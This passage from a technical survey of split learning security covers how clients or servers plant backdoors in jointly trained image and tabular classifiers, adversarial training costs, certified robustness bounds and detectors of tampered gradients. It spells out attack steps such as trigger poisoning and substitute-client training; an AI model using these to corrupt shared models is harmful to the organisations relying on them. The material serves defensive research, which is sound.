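MNIST is also an unusually easy task. Xie and Lyu report that, under the same combined attack, HealSplit reached 84.11% accuracy on FashionMNIST, 53.87% on CIFAR-10 and 72.27% on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion photographs. About two thirds of the HAM10000 photographs show ordinary moles, so a classifier that always gave that answer would be right about 67% of the time. The network trained with HealSplit was only about 5 points better, which is not enough for a hospital to use it.

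### Why defences from federated learning fit poorly

A federated server can compare the complete models that clients return after training from the same starting weights, for example by using Krum or the median of each weight. Split learning makes such comparisons harder because no party sees a complete update. In split federated learning, the fed server and the main server can each measure how much their own half has changed, but neither can tell from that half alone what the whole network predicts. In the toy network, reversing the sign of every weight in W₁ reverses every prediction, unless the signs in w₂ are also reversed, in which case the two changes cancel and the predictions stay the same.

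*SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) describes further difficulties that arise when clients train one after another. Each client starts from the weights that the previous client left, so even two honest clients with identical data produce different updates. Poisoning also spreads. If the third of ten clients plants a backdoor, the next seven train on a backdoored network, and excluding the third client's update at the end of the round would not remove the damage. Repeating the round without that client may not help either, because the attacker can control several clients and use another that has behaved well so far.

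Federated defences can help in some split systems. Krum outperformed HealSplit against false labels in the 2026 tests, where clients trained in parallel and their updates were easier to compare. Rieger and colleagues adapted Krum and two other federated defences to sequential training, and none stopped a backdoor. The attack's goal may explain part of the difference, since a backdoor needs to change the network's behaviour only on inputs that contain the trigger.

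### Backdoors planted by a client

Rieger and colleagues study the U-shaped form, in which a malicious client has the most freedom because it also controls the output layers and the loss. To plant a backdoor, the client adds the trigger to some of its training images, gives them the label it wants and trains as usual. The server layers learn to associate the trigger with that label, and later clients inherit the backdoor.

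Their defence, SafeSplit, runs on the server and checks each client's work before the next client starts. With ten clients, it does the following:

1. The server saves its layers after each client's turn and keeps the last ten versions.
2. It calculates how each turn changed the weights and applies a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses, to describe the change as a mixture of slow and fast waves. It keeps the slow waves, where Rieger and colleagues expect new behaviour to show up, and scores each version by its distance from the six most similar ones.
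3. It calculates a second score, the "rotational distance", which should reflect changes in the direction of the weights.
4. It accepts the latest version if that version is among the six lowest on both scores. Otherwise it goes back to the most recent version that passes, and the next client starts from there with the matching client and output layers.

Any two groups of six drawn from the same ten versions share at least two, so there is always a version to return to. But each group leaves out four versions even if every client is honest, so the rule probably discards some honest work. With no attack, SafeSplit lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy after 50 rounds from 69.3% to 66.6%.

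Despite its name, the rotational distance may mostly measure how much the weights changed. In the full version of the paper, Rieger and colleagues correct its formula, which now takes the arctangent of the weights instead of the angle between successive sets of weights. The arctangent of a small number is almost the number itself (the arctangent of 0.05 is 0.04996), so under this formula, doubling the change in the weights would roughly double the score, although the paper describes the measure as robust to scaling.

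Two of the ten clients in the experiments were malicious. The scores separated their updates from the honest ones, regardless of what the scores measure. The table gives the attack success rate and the network's accuracy on ordinary images, both in percent.

| Images | Trigger | Success, undefended | Success, SafeSplit | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, SafeSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Striped background behind a car | 59.3 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 62.7 |
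| CIFAR-10 | Pattern of pixels | 100.0 | 0.3 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| MNIST | Pattern of pixels | 86.2 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pattern of pixels | 93.3 | 0.1 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| Traffic signs | Pattern of pixels | 30.0 | 0.6 | 58.0 | 63.7 |

The striped background is the most worrying trigger because it occurs naturally. The network learned to classify cars in front of stripes as birds, so an attacker could use an unedited photograph, and a person inspecting it would find nothing wrong.

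Attackers who knew about SafeSplit did no better. Some added a penalty to their loss to keep both scores low, but the backdoor still never worked. Others trained the backdoor only into the output layers, which the server cannot inspect, and this failed even without a defence. However, the output part of the default network was a single small layer, and the server held 99.9% of the weights. In VGG11, another network from the same tests, the output part had 31% of the weights, which might be enough to hold a backdoor the server never sees.

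SafeSplit also needs most clients to be honest. *ZORRO* (2025) avoids this assumption by having the clients run the check themselves. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone verify a calculation without seeing the private values in it, to show one another that they ran the check correctly. The check can then also cover the input and output layers.

### Triggers in one client's activations

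Vertical split learning makes tampering harder for a client, because the client typically has no labels to falsify. To teach the network to associate a trigger with a class, it must find cases that belong to that class and add the trigger to them. In *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the attacker finds such cases starting from a single one it knows to be in the target class.

When the server requests activations for a case whose label the attacker doesn't know, the attacker instead sends those of a case it knows is in the target class, then checks the size of the returned gradient. If the unknown case is also in the target class, the substituted activations fit the server's label and the gradient is small. The toy network's gradient was 0.38 times the server's weights for label A and 0.62 times for label B, and the gap widens as the network becomes more confident. At a score of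 4, the factors are 0.02 and 0.98. The signal is less clear with several clients, because the honest clients' activations also affect the prediction.

The attacker then adds a fixed pattern to its activations for the cases it has identified. It concentrates the pattern on the activations that matter most and varies it at random so that the server layers do not learn just one exact version. After training, the attacker adds the pattern to any case it wants the server to assign to the target class. Across six data sets of images and financial records, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, although the attacker poisoned only 1% of the training cases.

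An attack that poisons such a small share of the data easily satisfies some common safety assumptions. *SecureSplit* (2026), a defence in which the server filters out poisoned activations, assumes that most of the training data are benign, on the grounds that an attacker who poisoned half or more would be easy to detect. An attacker who needs to poison only 1% can stay within that limit without weakening the attack.

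A trigger in the activations works only if the attacker can still send activations when the network is in use. *ProtoGuard-SL* contrasts such triggers with those in attacks like BadVFL, where the client puts the trigger into its raw data. A trigger in raw data could be more useful for fraud, because an accomplice's own record could contain it, for instance as an unusual combination of purchases, and the client's software would process the record normally.

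### Planting a backdoor from the server

Unlike a client, a server controls most of the network but cannot put a trigger into the training images. *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning* (Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek, 2023) tested whether a server could plant a backdoor anyway. The test gave the server generous advantages: the clients' labels, the architecture of the client layers, and a dataset as large as each client's and from the same source. The trigger was a square of 8 × 8 random pixels, covering about 8% of an MNIST image.

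In their main attack, the server secretly runs an imitation client on images that contain the trigger. It trains on the combined loss

L = αL_honest + (1 − α)L_backdoor

with α as low as 0.04. The attack reached a success rate of 100% on MNIST in the best case but mostly failed on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, where the best results were just under 79%, with only one layer on the client. The results were usually worse when the client held more layers. A second attack used a neural network to convert some of the honest activations into imitations of triggered ones before the server layers processed them. Its success rate was mostly close to zero.

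Tajalli and colleagues explain the failure by noting that the gradient for a client weight is the returned error signal multiplied by the input to that weight. The server can falsify only the error signal, and the input always comes from a clean image.

The first attack's results may have a simpler explanation. L_backdoor depends on the imitation client's activations and not on the honest client's, so its gradient with respect to the honest client's activations is zero. The honest client therefore receives only its ordinary gradient, multiplied by α. If the program followed this description, the attack poisoned the server layers but never directly trained the client layers on the trigger. It could then succeed only where client layers that had not been trained on the trigger happened to pass it on. This fits the results on MNIST, which Tajalli and colleagues attribute to images so simple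 that the trigger survives the first few layers.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues, in *Chronic Poisoning*, presented at a 2024 conference, found a way to send the client layers a useful signal. Their attack has three stages:

1. During normal training, the server trains substitute client layers on a small dataset of its own, some of which contains the trigger. A small extra network learns to tell triggered activations from clean ones, which makes the substitute more sensitive to the trigger.
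2. The server trains the substitute and its own layers together, without the clients, until the combination responds reliably to the trigger.
3. Training with the clients resumes. A discriminator learns to distinguish the clients' activations from the substitute's, and the server returns gradients that push the real client layers to produce activations like the substitute's. It also returns gradients for the ordinary task to preserve accuracy.

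Ten clients trained ResNet-18, and the trigger was a white square. The table gives results in percent for the deeper of two cuts.

| Images | Backdoor success | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.8 | 99.1 | 94.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 97.4 | 92.6 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.8 | 93.9 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.2 | 56.1 | 51.4 |

This overturns the broader conclusion of 2023 that a server can hardly plant a backdoor without access to the client side. Yu and colleagues' server succeeded on all three of the earlier datasets and needed far less data, with 500 images for MNIST and 2,500 for CIFAR-10. The attack worked better when the client held more layers. With fewer client layers, backdoor success fell to 88.5% on MNIST and 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Yu and colleagues suggest that more client layers leave more room to learn the trigger, which is plausible once the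 server can train those layers.

The clients' layers never process a triggered image during training in this attack either, so Tajalli and colleagues' argument about clean inputs does not rule out a backdoor. The client layers apparently become similar enough to the substitute to respond to the white square in the same way. Some of the attack's success may also come from the server layers, which have learned to respond to any trace of the square that reaches them.

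The attack lowers accuracy by about 5 points, although Yu and colleagues describe it as imperceptible to clients. On MNIST, the error rate rises more than sixfold, from 0.9% to 5.7%. Clients who had trained a similar network before might become suspicious. The server's data also matched the clients' images ideally, because Yu and colleagues took both from the same collection.

Retraining may weaken a backdoor after the clients receive the complete network. Tajalli and colleagues took a network whose backdoor worked every time on MNIST and retrained only its final layer on clean MNIST images, which reduced the success rate to 57.41%. Retraining that layer for other tasks reduced the rate to 0.25% for handwritten letters and 3.2% for clothing. The backdoor was one of their own, and a backdoor that the client layers have learned to recognise may be harder to remove.

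Both server attacks also require the clients' labels, which the server has in the vanilla form. In the U-shaped form, the server would have to replace the output layers it lacks, as well as the client layers, before it could train a substitute to produce a chosen class.

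## Defences and what they cost across the cut

Defences against poisoning filter what participants send during training, so they do not stop adversarial examples, which can fool a network that every party trained honestly. Split learning researchers have largely neglected this problem. Shabbir and colleagues list 23 papers on defences, covering data reconstruction, label inference, hijacked training, poisoning and backdoors, but name no defence against adversarial examples. An operator who wants one has to adapt methods developed for ordinary networks, most of which assume that one party holds every layer.

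### Adversarial training with half a network each

Adversarial training is the usual defence. The network learns from altered inputs that make its loss as high as possible:

min over the weights of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f₂(f₁(x + δ)), y) ]

The defender normally finds δ with PGD. In a split network, each PGD step takes a full exchange between client and server:

1. The client computes f₁(x + δ) and sends the activations.
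2. The server finishes the forward pass, works backwards to the cut and returns ∂L/∂z, without changing its weights.
3. The client continues the backward pass to the pixels and updates δ.

After the last PGD step, the two sides carry out an ordinary training step on the altered images.

*TL++* (2026) reports that traffic per example is proportional to the number of activations at the cut. If the cut layer outputs 64 channels of 32 × 32 four-byte values, one image needs 256 KiB and a batch of 128 needs 32 MiB. The returned gradient is the same size, so a normal training step moves 64 MiB. Ten PGD steps add ten more exchanges, for a total of 704 MiB.

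On a 100-megabit-per-second connection, the transfers for one batch would take 59 seconds instead of 5.4. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 6.4 hours instead of 35 minutes, excluding computation. The U-shaped form adds a second exchange at the output layers to every step.

A bottleneck or a deeper cut would reduce the traffic. In the standard VGG16, moving the cut from the first block to the last reduces the number of activations about 32-fold, but the client then has to run nearly the whole network eleven times per batch. Replacing PGD with FGSM would reduce the total to 128 MiB, but the model would then be trained against a weaker attack.

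In federated learning, each client holds the whole network, so it can run PGD without exchanging data with the server. *Sylva* (Qi, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) also reduces what clients upload afterwards by using LoRA, which freezes a pretrained model and trains small additions to it. For one vision transformer, this cuts the number of trained parameters from 84.84 million to 2.06 million, so each upload is about 8 MiB. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, LoRA raised the transformer's accuracy under attack from 59.02% to 61.14% but lowered a ResNet18's from 54.36% to 48.22%. LoRA would not solve the communication problem in split learning, because the activations stay the same size however few weights the parties train.

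The additional exchanges can also help attackers. A malicious client receives ten exact gradients from the same network, whereas in ordinary training the server's weights change after each one. A malicious server could return useless gradients during the PGD steps, so that the clients train on images barely harder than the originals. In the U-shaped form, a client computes the loss itself, so it could notice this by checking whether the loss rises.

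No one appears to have published a test of this procedure on a split network. If the clients and server are honest, it should work as well as it does on a whole network, because splitting doesn't change the gradients. It would also have the same limits. For example, training against changes of up to 8/255 gives no assurance against changes of up to 0.3, the budget Fan and colleagues used for SLADV.

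### Perturbing only the activations

The server could instead run PGD on the activations it has already received to find a δ that makes f₂(z + δ) wrong. In the vanilla form, the server has everything it needs, including the labels, so the traffic stays at 64 MiB. In the U-shaped form, the client must send a gradient from the output layers at each step. If the server's output is 512 values per image, ten steps add only 5 MiB per batch.

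This defence trains the server layers to withstand small changes to the activations, whether made by an interceptor or a client. It does not by itself protect against altered inputs, because the client layers may turn a small change to an image into a large change at the cut. In the toy network, the server's answer stays the same if each activation changes by less than 0.33. But changing each input coordinate by 0.2 flips the class, because W₁ turns that into a change of 0.4 in each activation.

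The closest recent evidence is the 2026 simulation of over-the-air attacks on CIFAR-100, in which an adversarially trained system still misclassified about two thirds of the images. Defenders should therefore not expect adversarial training to stop most attacks, even when it is designed for the type of attack they face.

### How far stability at the cut protects the input

The two halves' properties can be combined into a guarantee. Suppose the client layers never stretch the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of L:

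‖f₁(x′) − f₁(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

Suppose also that the server's answer stays the same as long as the activations are within a distance r of f₁(x). If x′ is within r/L of x, its activations are within L × r/L = r of f₁(x), so the answer doesn't change. With r = 0.64 and L = 4, the input is safe against any change of length up to 0.16. The client works out L, the server works out r, and one sends its number to the other, so neither has to reveal its layers.

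In the toy network, using the max norm, L is 2 and r is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.333. The guarantee, r/L, is therefore about 0.167, which is exactly the budget at which an attack first succeeds. The two match because the input change that moves the activations furthest also moves them in the direction that hurts the server most. If w₂ were (1, −0.5), the score would be −0.3 and r would be 0.2, giving a guarantee of 0.1, but the input would be safe up to 0.3 because the two activations' effects on the score would partly cancel.

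The ratio r/L, unlike a fixed ε at the cut, does not depend on the scale of the activations. Dividing W₁ by 10 and multiplying w₂ by 10 divides both L and r by 10, so the ratio stays the same. For the same reason, L1 regularisation of the client layers helps here only if the server layers do not grow to compensate.

The guarantee usually covers only small changes. An ℓ2 length of 0.16, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, allows each of its 3,072 values to change by about 0.003. If pixels run from 0 to 1, changing every value by the usual 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74, and SLADV's 0.3 gives 16.6, about 100 times the 0.16 in the example.

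Adding client layers weakens the guarantee further if L is bounded by multiplying the bounds for the individual layers. If each layer at most doubles distances, two layers give L = 4 and four give L = 16, which lowers the guarantee to 0.04. The true L may be much smaller than the product, but finding it is hard. The server also has to prove that there are no errors within r, and PGD failing to find one doesn't prove this.

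### Training each half separately

*FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general form of this argument for a network cut into any number of modules. The whole network is robust if every module keeps the change in its output within a known limit when its input changes by no more than the previous module's limit, and if the last module is robust to the change that reaches it. *FADE* (2022) had already derived conditions under which robust modules make a robust network.

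Tang and colleagues wanted to make adversarial training possible on phones and other devices that can't hold the whole model in memory. They cut VGG16 into seven modules and trained them in order. They gave each module a temporary linear output layer so that a device could calculate a loss and run PGD without the later modules. After training a module, they froze it and used its outputs to train the next one.

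The table compares this with adversarial training of the whole network. Accuracy is in percent. The attack was 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. Caltech-256 contains larger photographs in 256 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | Caltech-256, ordinary | Caltech-256, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 79.74 | 56.76 | 46.56 | 19.76 |
| Modules, with capable devices training several together | 77.79 | 59.22 | 45.04 | 19.74 |
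| Modules, strictly one at a time | 71.66 | 57.18 | 14.67 | 7.93 |

A split network could use the same idea. The clients would first train their layers against altered images, using a temporary output layer and their own labels. They would then freeze those layers and send activations to the server, which would train its layers against altered activations. Each PGD step would run on a single machine. In the vanilla form, a batch would need only 32 MiB of traffic because the clients would no longer need gradients from the server.

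This scheme would also prevent a malicious server from using false gradients to steer the client layers, as SLADV does, and a malicious client would get no gradients to help it copy the server layers. But the clients would have to share or average their layers during the first stage, and the last row of the table shows how much accuracy strictly separate training can lose on a harder task. A split network might lose less because it has only two or three parts instead of seven. The scheme is derived from federated experiments, and nobody appears to have tried it in split learning.

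It also would not automatically come with a proof. To limit how far an attack can move a module's output z, Tang and colleagues add a penalty of (μ/2)‖z‖² to the loss, and show that

‖Δz‖₂ ≤ g/μ + √(2c/μ + g²/μ²)

Here g is the length of the loss gradient at z, and c is the most that the attack can raise the module's loss. They found that values of μ up to 10⁻⁵ improved robustness slightly, but values of 10⁻⁴ or more could stop training from converging. With μ = 10⁻⁵, g = 0 and c = 0.1, the penalty guarantees only that z moves by less than 141, which is too loose to certify much. They also trained later modules on smaller changes than their theorem requires, because changes of the full size lowered accuracy. The robustness in the table was therefore measured only against particular attacks, and stronger ones might lower it.

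### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing is one way to prove a value of r. The server adds random noise to the activations many times, runs its layers on each noisy copy and returns the class that wins most often. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a standard theorem guarantees that the winner stays the same for any change to the activations of ℓ2 length below

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

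where p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, r is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, the value in the earlier example. The server can only estimate p, so it has to allow for chance. It would need about 930 votes out of 1,000 to be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9.

In randomized smoothing, if the server adds the noise after the cut, the client sends its activations once and the server runs 1,000 forward passes. If the client adds noise to the image instead, it must send new activations for each noisy copy. At 256 KiB each, 1,000 copies would take 250 MiB for a single prediction. However, noise on the image gives a direct guarantee for the input, without the loss that comes from dividing by L, the Lipschitz constant of the client's layers.

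Yao and colleagues used a simpler version of this in vertical split learning, taking a vote over noisy activations. They measured attack success but did not calculate a certified radius. The combination of smoothing at the cut and the r/L guarantee for inputs has not been tested in split learning.

### The noise layer in SplitFed

Thapa and colleagues added two kinds of noise to split federated learning, only one of which concerns adversarial examples. Both come from differential privacy, which limits how much any one piece of data can affect a result. This limit is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget requires more noise.

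The first kind of noise is added to the gradients that clients use to update their layers. It limits how much one training record can affect those layers' weights. This is a privacy guarantee, and it doesn't ensure that the trained network will give the same answer when someone alters a few pixels of a new image.

The second kind follows a method called PixelDP, which treats the parts of a single input as the data to protect. The client adds noise to the output of an early layer, with a scale of Δ/ε′. Here Δ is the most that the layer's output can change per unit of change in the input, and ε′ is the privacy budget. If the expected score for a class is E(x), this noise ensures that

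E(x) ≤ e^ε′ · E(x + δ)

for every change δ of size 1 or less. The same limit holds in the other direction. An attack can therefore divide the winning class's expected score by at most e^ε′ and multiply a rival's by at most e^ε′. The prediction is safe if the winner's score is more than e^(2ε′) times the runner-up's. For a change of size ρ, the factor is e^(2ρε′).

Thapa and colleagues tested how the noise affects accuracy, using the image classifier AlexNet on handwritten digits with five clients. The last column below gives the formula's result for an image whose top class scores 0.8 and whose runner-up scores 0.2.

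| Privacy budget ε′ | Accuracy (%) | Score ratio needed for a change of size 1 | Largest safe change at a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 2.7 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 64 | 7.4 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 73 | 55 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 77 | 22,026 | 0.14 |
| No noise layer | 78 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The size of a change depends on the norm the client used to calculate Δ. If that norm adds up the changes to all pixels, changing one pixel by 0.35 uses up a limit of 0.35. Budgets that preserve accuracy therefore certify robustness only to very small changes. Even without the noise layer, accuracy was only 78%, because the clients also added noise to their gradients under a strict budget of 0.5.

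The limits in the last two columns are what the method could offer, but SplitFed did not establish them. It left the mathematical guarantees to future work and tested no adversarial attacks. A proof needs the largest ratio over all possible pairs of inputs. SplitFed's formula for Δ takes the largest ratio over pairs of samples, and an attacker may choose an input unlike any of them, for which the ratio is larger. A proof also needs an estimate of the expected scores, so the client has to send many noisy versions of each image when it asks for a prediction.

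Those repeated transmissions would undermine the privacy the noise was meant to provide, because the server could average out the noise. By the simplest accounting rule, 1,000 transmissions at ε′ = 0.5 use a total privacy budget of 500, which is too large to give any practical protection. If the server adds the smoothing noise instead, the client needs to send its activations only once.

### Detecting altered gradients

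Clients can also watch for a server that tampers with training. Existing detectors are designed mainly to catch the feature-space hijacking attack from *Unleashing the Tiger*. In that attack, the server abandons the clients' task and returns gradients that make their activations resemble those of a network it can invert, so it can reconstruct their images. Unlike gradients from honest training, these gradients do not depend on the labels.

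*SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) lets the client test whether the server is hijacking training. The client occasionally sends a batch with random labels and compares the returned gradients with those from correctly labelled batches. In the toy network, an honest server returns −0.38w₂ for the true label and 0.62w₂ for the false one, so the second gradient points the opposite way and is 1.6 times as long. A hijacking server would return much the same gradient for both labels.

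To turn this into a score, the client collects the gradients F from fake batches and R from regular ones, and divides R at random into R₁ and R₂. It then calculates

S = [θ(F, R) · d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂) · d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂)]

where θ is the angle between the summed gradients of two sets and d is the difference between their average lengths. A sigmoid function converts 7S into a score between 0 and 1. Honest servers scored close to 1 in the experiments, and hijacking servers never scored above 0.8. A cautious client can wait and take a majority vote over groups of scores, which causes fewer false alarms but gives the attacker more time.

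The client discards the gradients from fake batches, but the server still learns from the false labels. Making 10% of batches fake did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but it lengthened an epoch on CIFAR-10 from 19.7 to 24.2 seconds. A bigger problem is that a server can look for batches with unusually high losses and answer those honestly. Clients can make this harder by randomising only a few labels per batch, or by using the U-shaped form, where the server does not see the loss.

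According to Liu and colleagues, the Gradients Scrutinizer looks for hijacking without fake batches, using only properties of the gradients that the server returns in normal training. In classification, honest gradients should be more alike for two images with the same label than for two with different labels, and hijacking weakens this pattern.

The researchers behind SplitGuard later developed another passive detector with two colleagues. Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023), in *SplitOut*, have the client briefly train a complete network by itself on about 1% of its data and save the resulting gradients as examples of honest ones. During real training, it compares each gradient from the server with these examples using the local outlier factor:

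LOF(g) = average density around g's neighbours / density around g

The client gives each gradient an outlier score, which is near 1 for an ordinary gradient and higher for an isolated one. It reports an attack when most of the last ten gradients are outliers. This works because gradients from an honest server cluster tightly, while those from a server hijacking the training are scattered.

The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector caught and the percentage of honest training runs in which it raised a false alarm. All the tests covered the first epoch.

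| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms, MNIST | False alarms, FashionMNIST | False alarms, CIFAR-10 | False alarms, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitGuard, fastest rule | 100 | 1 | 9 | 20 | 90 |
| SplitGuard, voting rule | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
| SplitOut, 1% of data | 98–100 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| SplitOut, wrong architecture, 75% of data | 100 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

SplitOut usually caught attacks after little more than 1% of the first epoch, while SplitGuard's voting rule took more than half the epoch. The attacks included a backdoor, one that used knowledge of how SplitGuard worked, and one in which the server returned the average of honest and hijacked gradients. Of these, SplitOut missed only the last, in 2% of runs on two datasets.

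False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of clients grows. If ten clients each have an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 18%. At 14% each, it is 78%. SplitGuard can also make an honest client look malicious, because a server that filters out poisoned data, for example by looking for activations that don't fit their labels, may treat its fake batches as an attack.

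### Would a detector catch SLADV?

Nobody appears to have tested any of these detectors on SLADV. Fan and colleagues thought clients could not detect the attack, but like hijacking, it makes the gradient that the server returns depend less on the labels. The server returns g₁ + αg₂, and only the honest gradient g₁ depends on the labels, so their influence shrinks as α grows.

To see the effect in the toy network, let g₂ be (0.6, 0.8) and suppose the client submits the same input twice, once with the true label and once with the false one. The table shows the angle between the two returned gradients, alongside the accuracy drop that Fan and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 at the same α.

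| α | Angle between the gradients, toy network | Accuracy drop in Fan and colleagues' test (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180° | 12.58 |
| 0.1 | 169° | 21.33 |
| 1 | 28° | 29.86 |
| 100 | 0.3° | 31.08 |

At α = 0.1, the server still looks almost honest, while at α = 1 the label makes much less difference. The α at which a real client would notice depends on the length of its honest gradients. These tend to shrink as the network learns, while g₂ keeps its length, so a fixed α should become easier to detect over time.

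SplitOut's result against averaged gradients also suggests that it would catch SLADV at high values of α. A careful server could respond by lowering α. At α = 0 the server returns only honest gradients, so a gradient detector has nothing to find, but the attack still does some damage. Detection could therefore limit the damage but not prevent it.

SplitOut is also weak against attacks that begin late in training. Its examples of honest gradients come from the start of training, and Erdoğan and colleagues acknowledge that honest gradients from a later epoch may look like outliers by comparison. A client that ignored late alarms for this reason would miss an attack like *Chronic Poisoning*, in which the server trains honestly at first and begins to implant its backdoor later.

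### Authenticating messages

Ordinary cryptography protects against an interceptor better than any change to the network does. In authenticated encryption, the client and server share a secret key. The sender encrypts the activations and attaches a short tag calculated from the message and the key. The receiver recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. An interceptor without the key cannot read the activations, and its chance of forging a valid tag is negligible. This protection holds for changes of any size, so it does not depend on ε, r or L.

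The authentication tag typically takes 16 bytes, which is negligible next to 256 KiB of activations. The parties should also authenticate a case number and a sequence number with each message, so that an interceptor cannot replay a genuine message from another patient's scan. They should protect the gradients sent during training and the server's predictions in the same way. An interceptor can still deny the client an answer by blocking messages, but blocking does not produce a false answer.

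Some of the wireless systems described earlier cannot use a tag in this way because they transmit activations as a noisy analogue signal. The receiver's network tolerates small errors in that signal, but a tag requires every bit to arrive intact, so ordinary radio noise would make the receiver reject genuine messages too. To use a tag, the sender would have to convert the activations into a digital message with error correction, which would lose some of the efficiency these systems are designed for.

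Authentication proves who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the sender computed it honestly. Distorted activations like those in *Pigeon-SL* (2025), the poisoned gradients in *ZORRO* and the gradients from SLADV's server would all carry valid tags. So would the activations of an adversarial image that a client processed correctly.

Homomorphic encryption goes further by letting a server compute on activations it cannot read. SLADV's server could then no longer read the activations it uses to train its substitute model. Liu and colleagues judge that homomorphic encryption currently requires too much computation and traffic for fine-tuning language models.

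### Defences compared

| Defence | Attacker it covers | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training across the cut | Anyone who alters inputs within the trained budget | 704 MiB per batch instead of 64 in the example; lower ordinary accuracy | Established for whole networks; no known test in split learning |
| Adversarial training on activations | Interceptor or client that makes small changes at the cut | More server computation; no extra traffic in the vanilla form | Related test on a simulated radio link; does not by itself cover altered inputs |
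| Separate adversarial training of each half | Anyone who alters inputs within the trained budget | Possible loss of accuracy; clients run PGD on their own layers | Federated tests by Tang and colleagues; untested in split learning |
| Smoothing at the server, with the r/L bound | Interceptor within r; altered inputs within r/L | About 1,000 server passes per prediction; client must bound L | Proof for inputs derived here from known results; Yao and colleagues tested a simpler vote |
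| PixelDP noise at the client | Altered inputs, if the client certifies each prediction | Accuracy fell from 78% to 64% at ε′ = 1; many transmissions per prediction | Thapa and colleagues measured accuracy only |
| SplitGuard | Server that returns false gradients | About 22% more training time; some batches with random labels | Caught every hijacking attack tested; untested on SLADV |
| SplitOut | Server that returns false gradients from the start | Brief training of a complete network by the client | Caught 98–100% of attacks tested; untested on SLADV |
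| Authenticated encryption | Interceptor only | A few bytes per message; key management | Standard cryptography; no protection from dishonest clients or servers |
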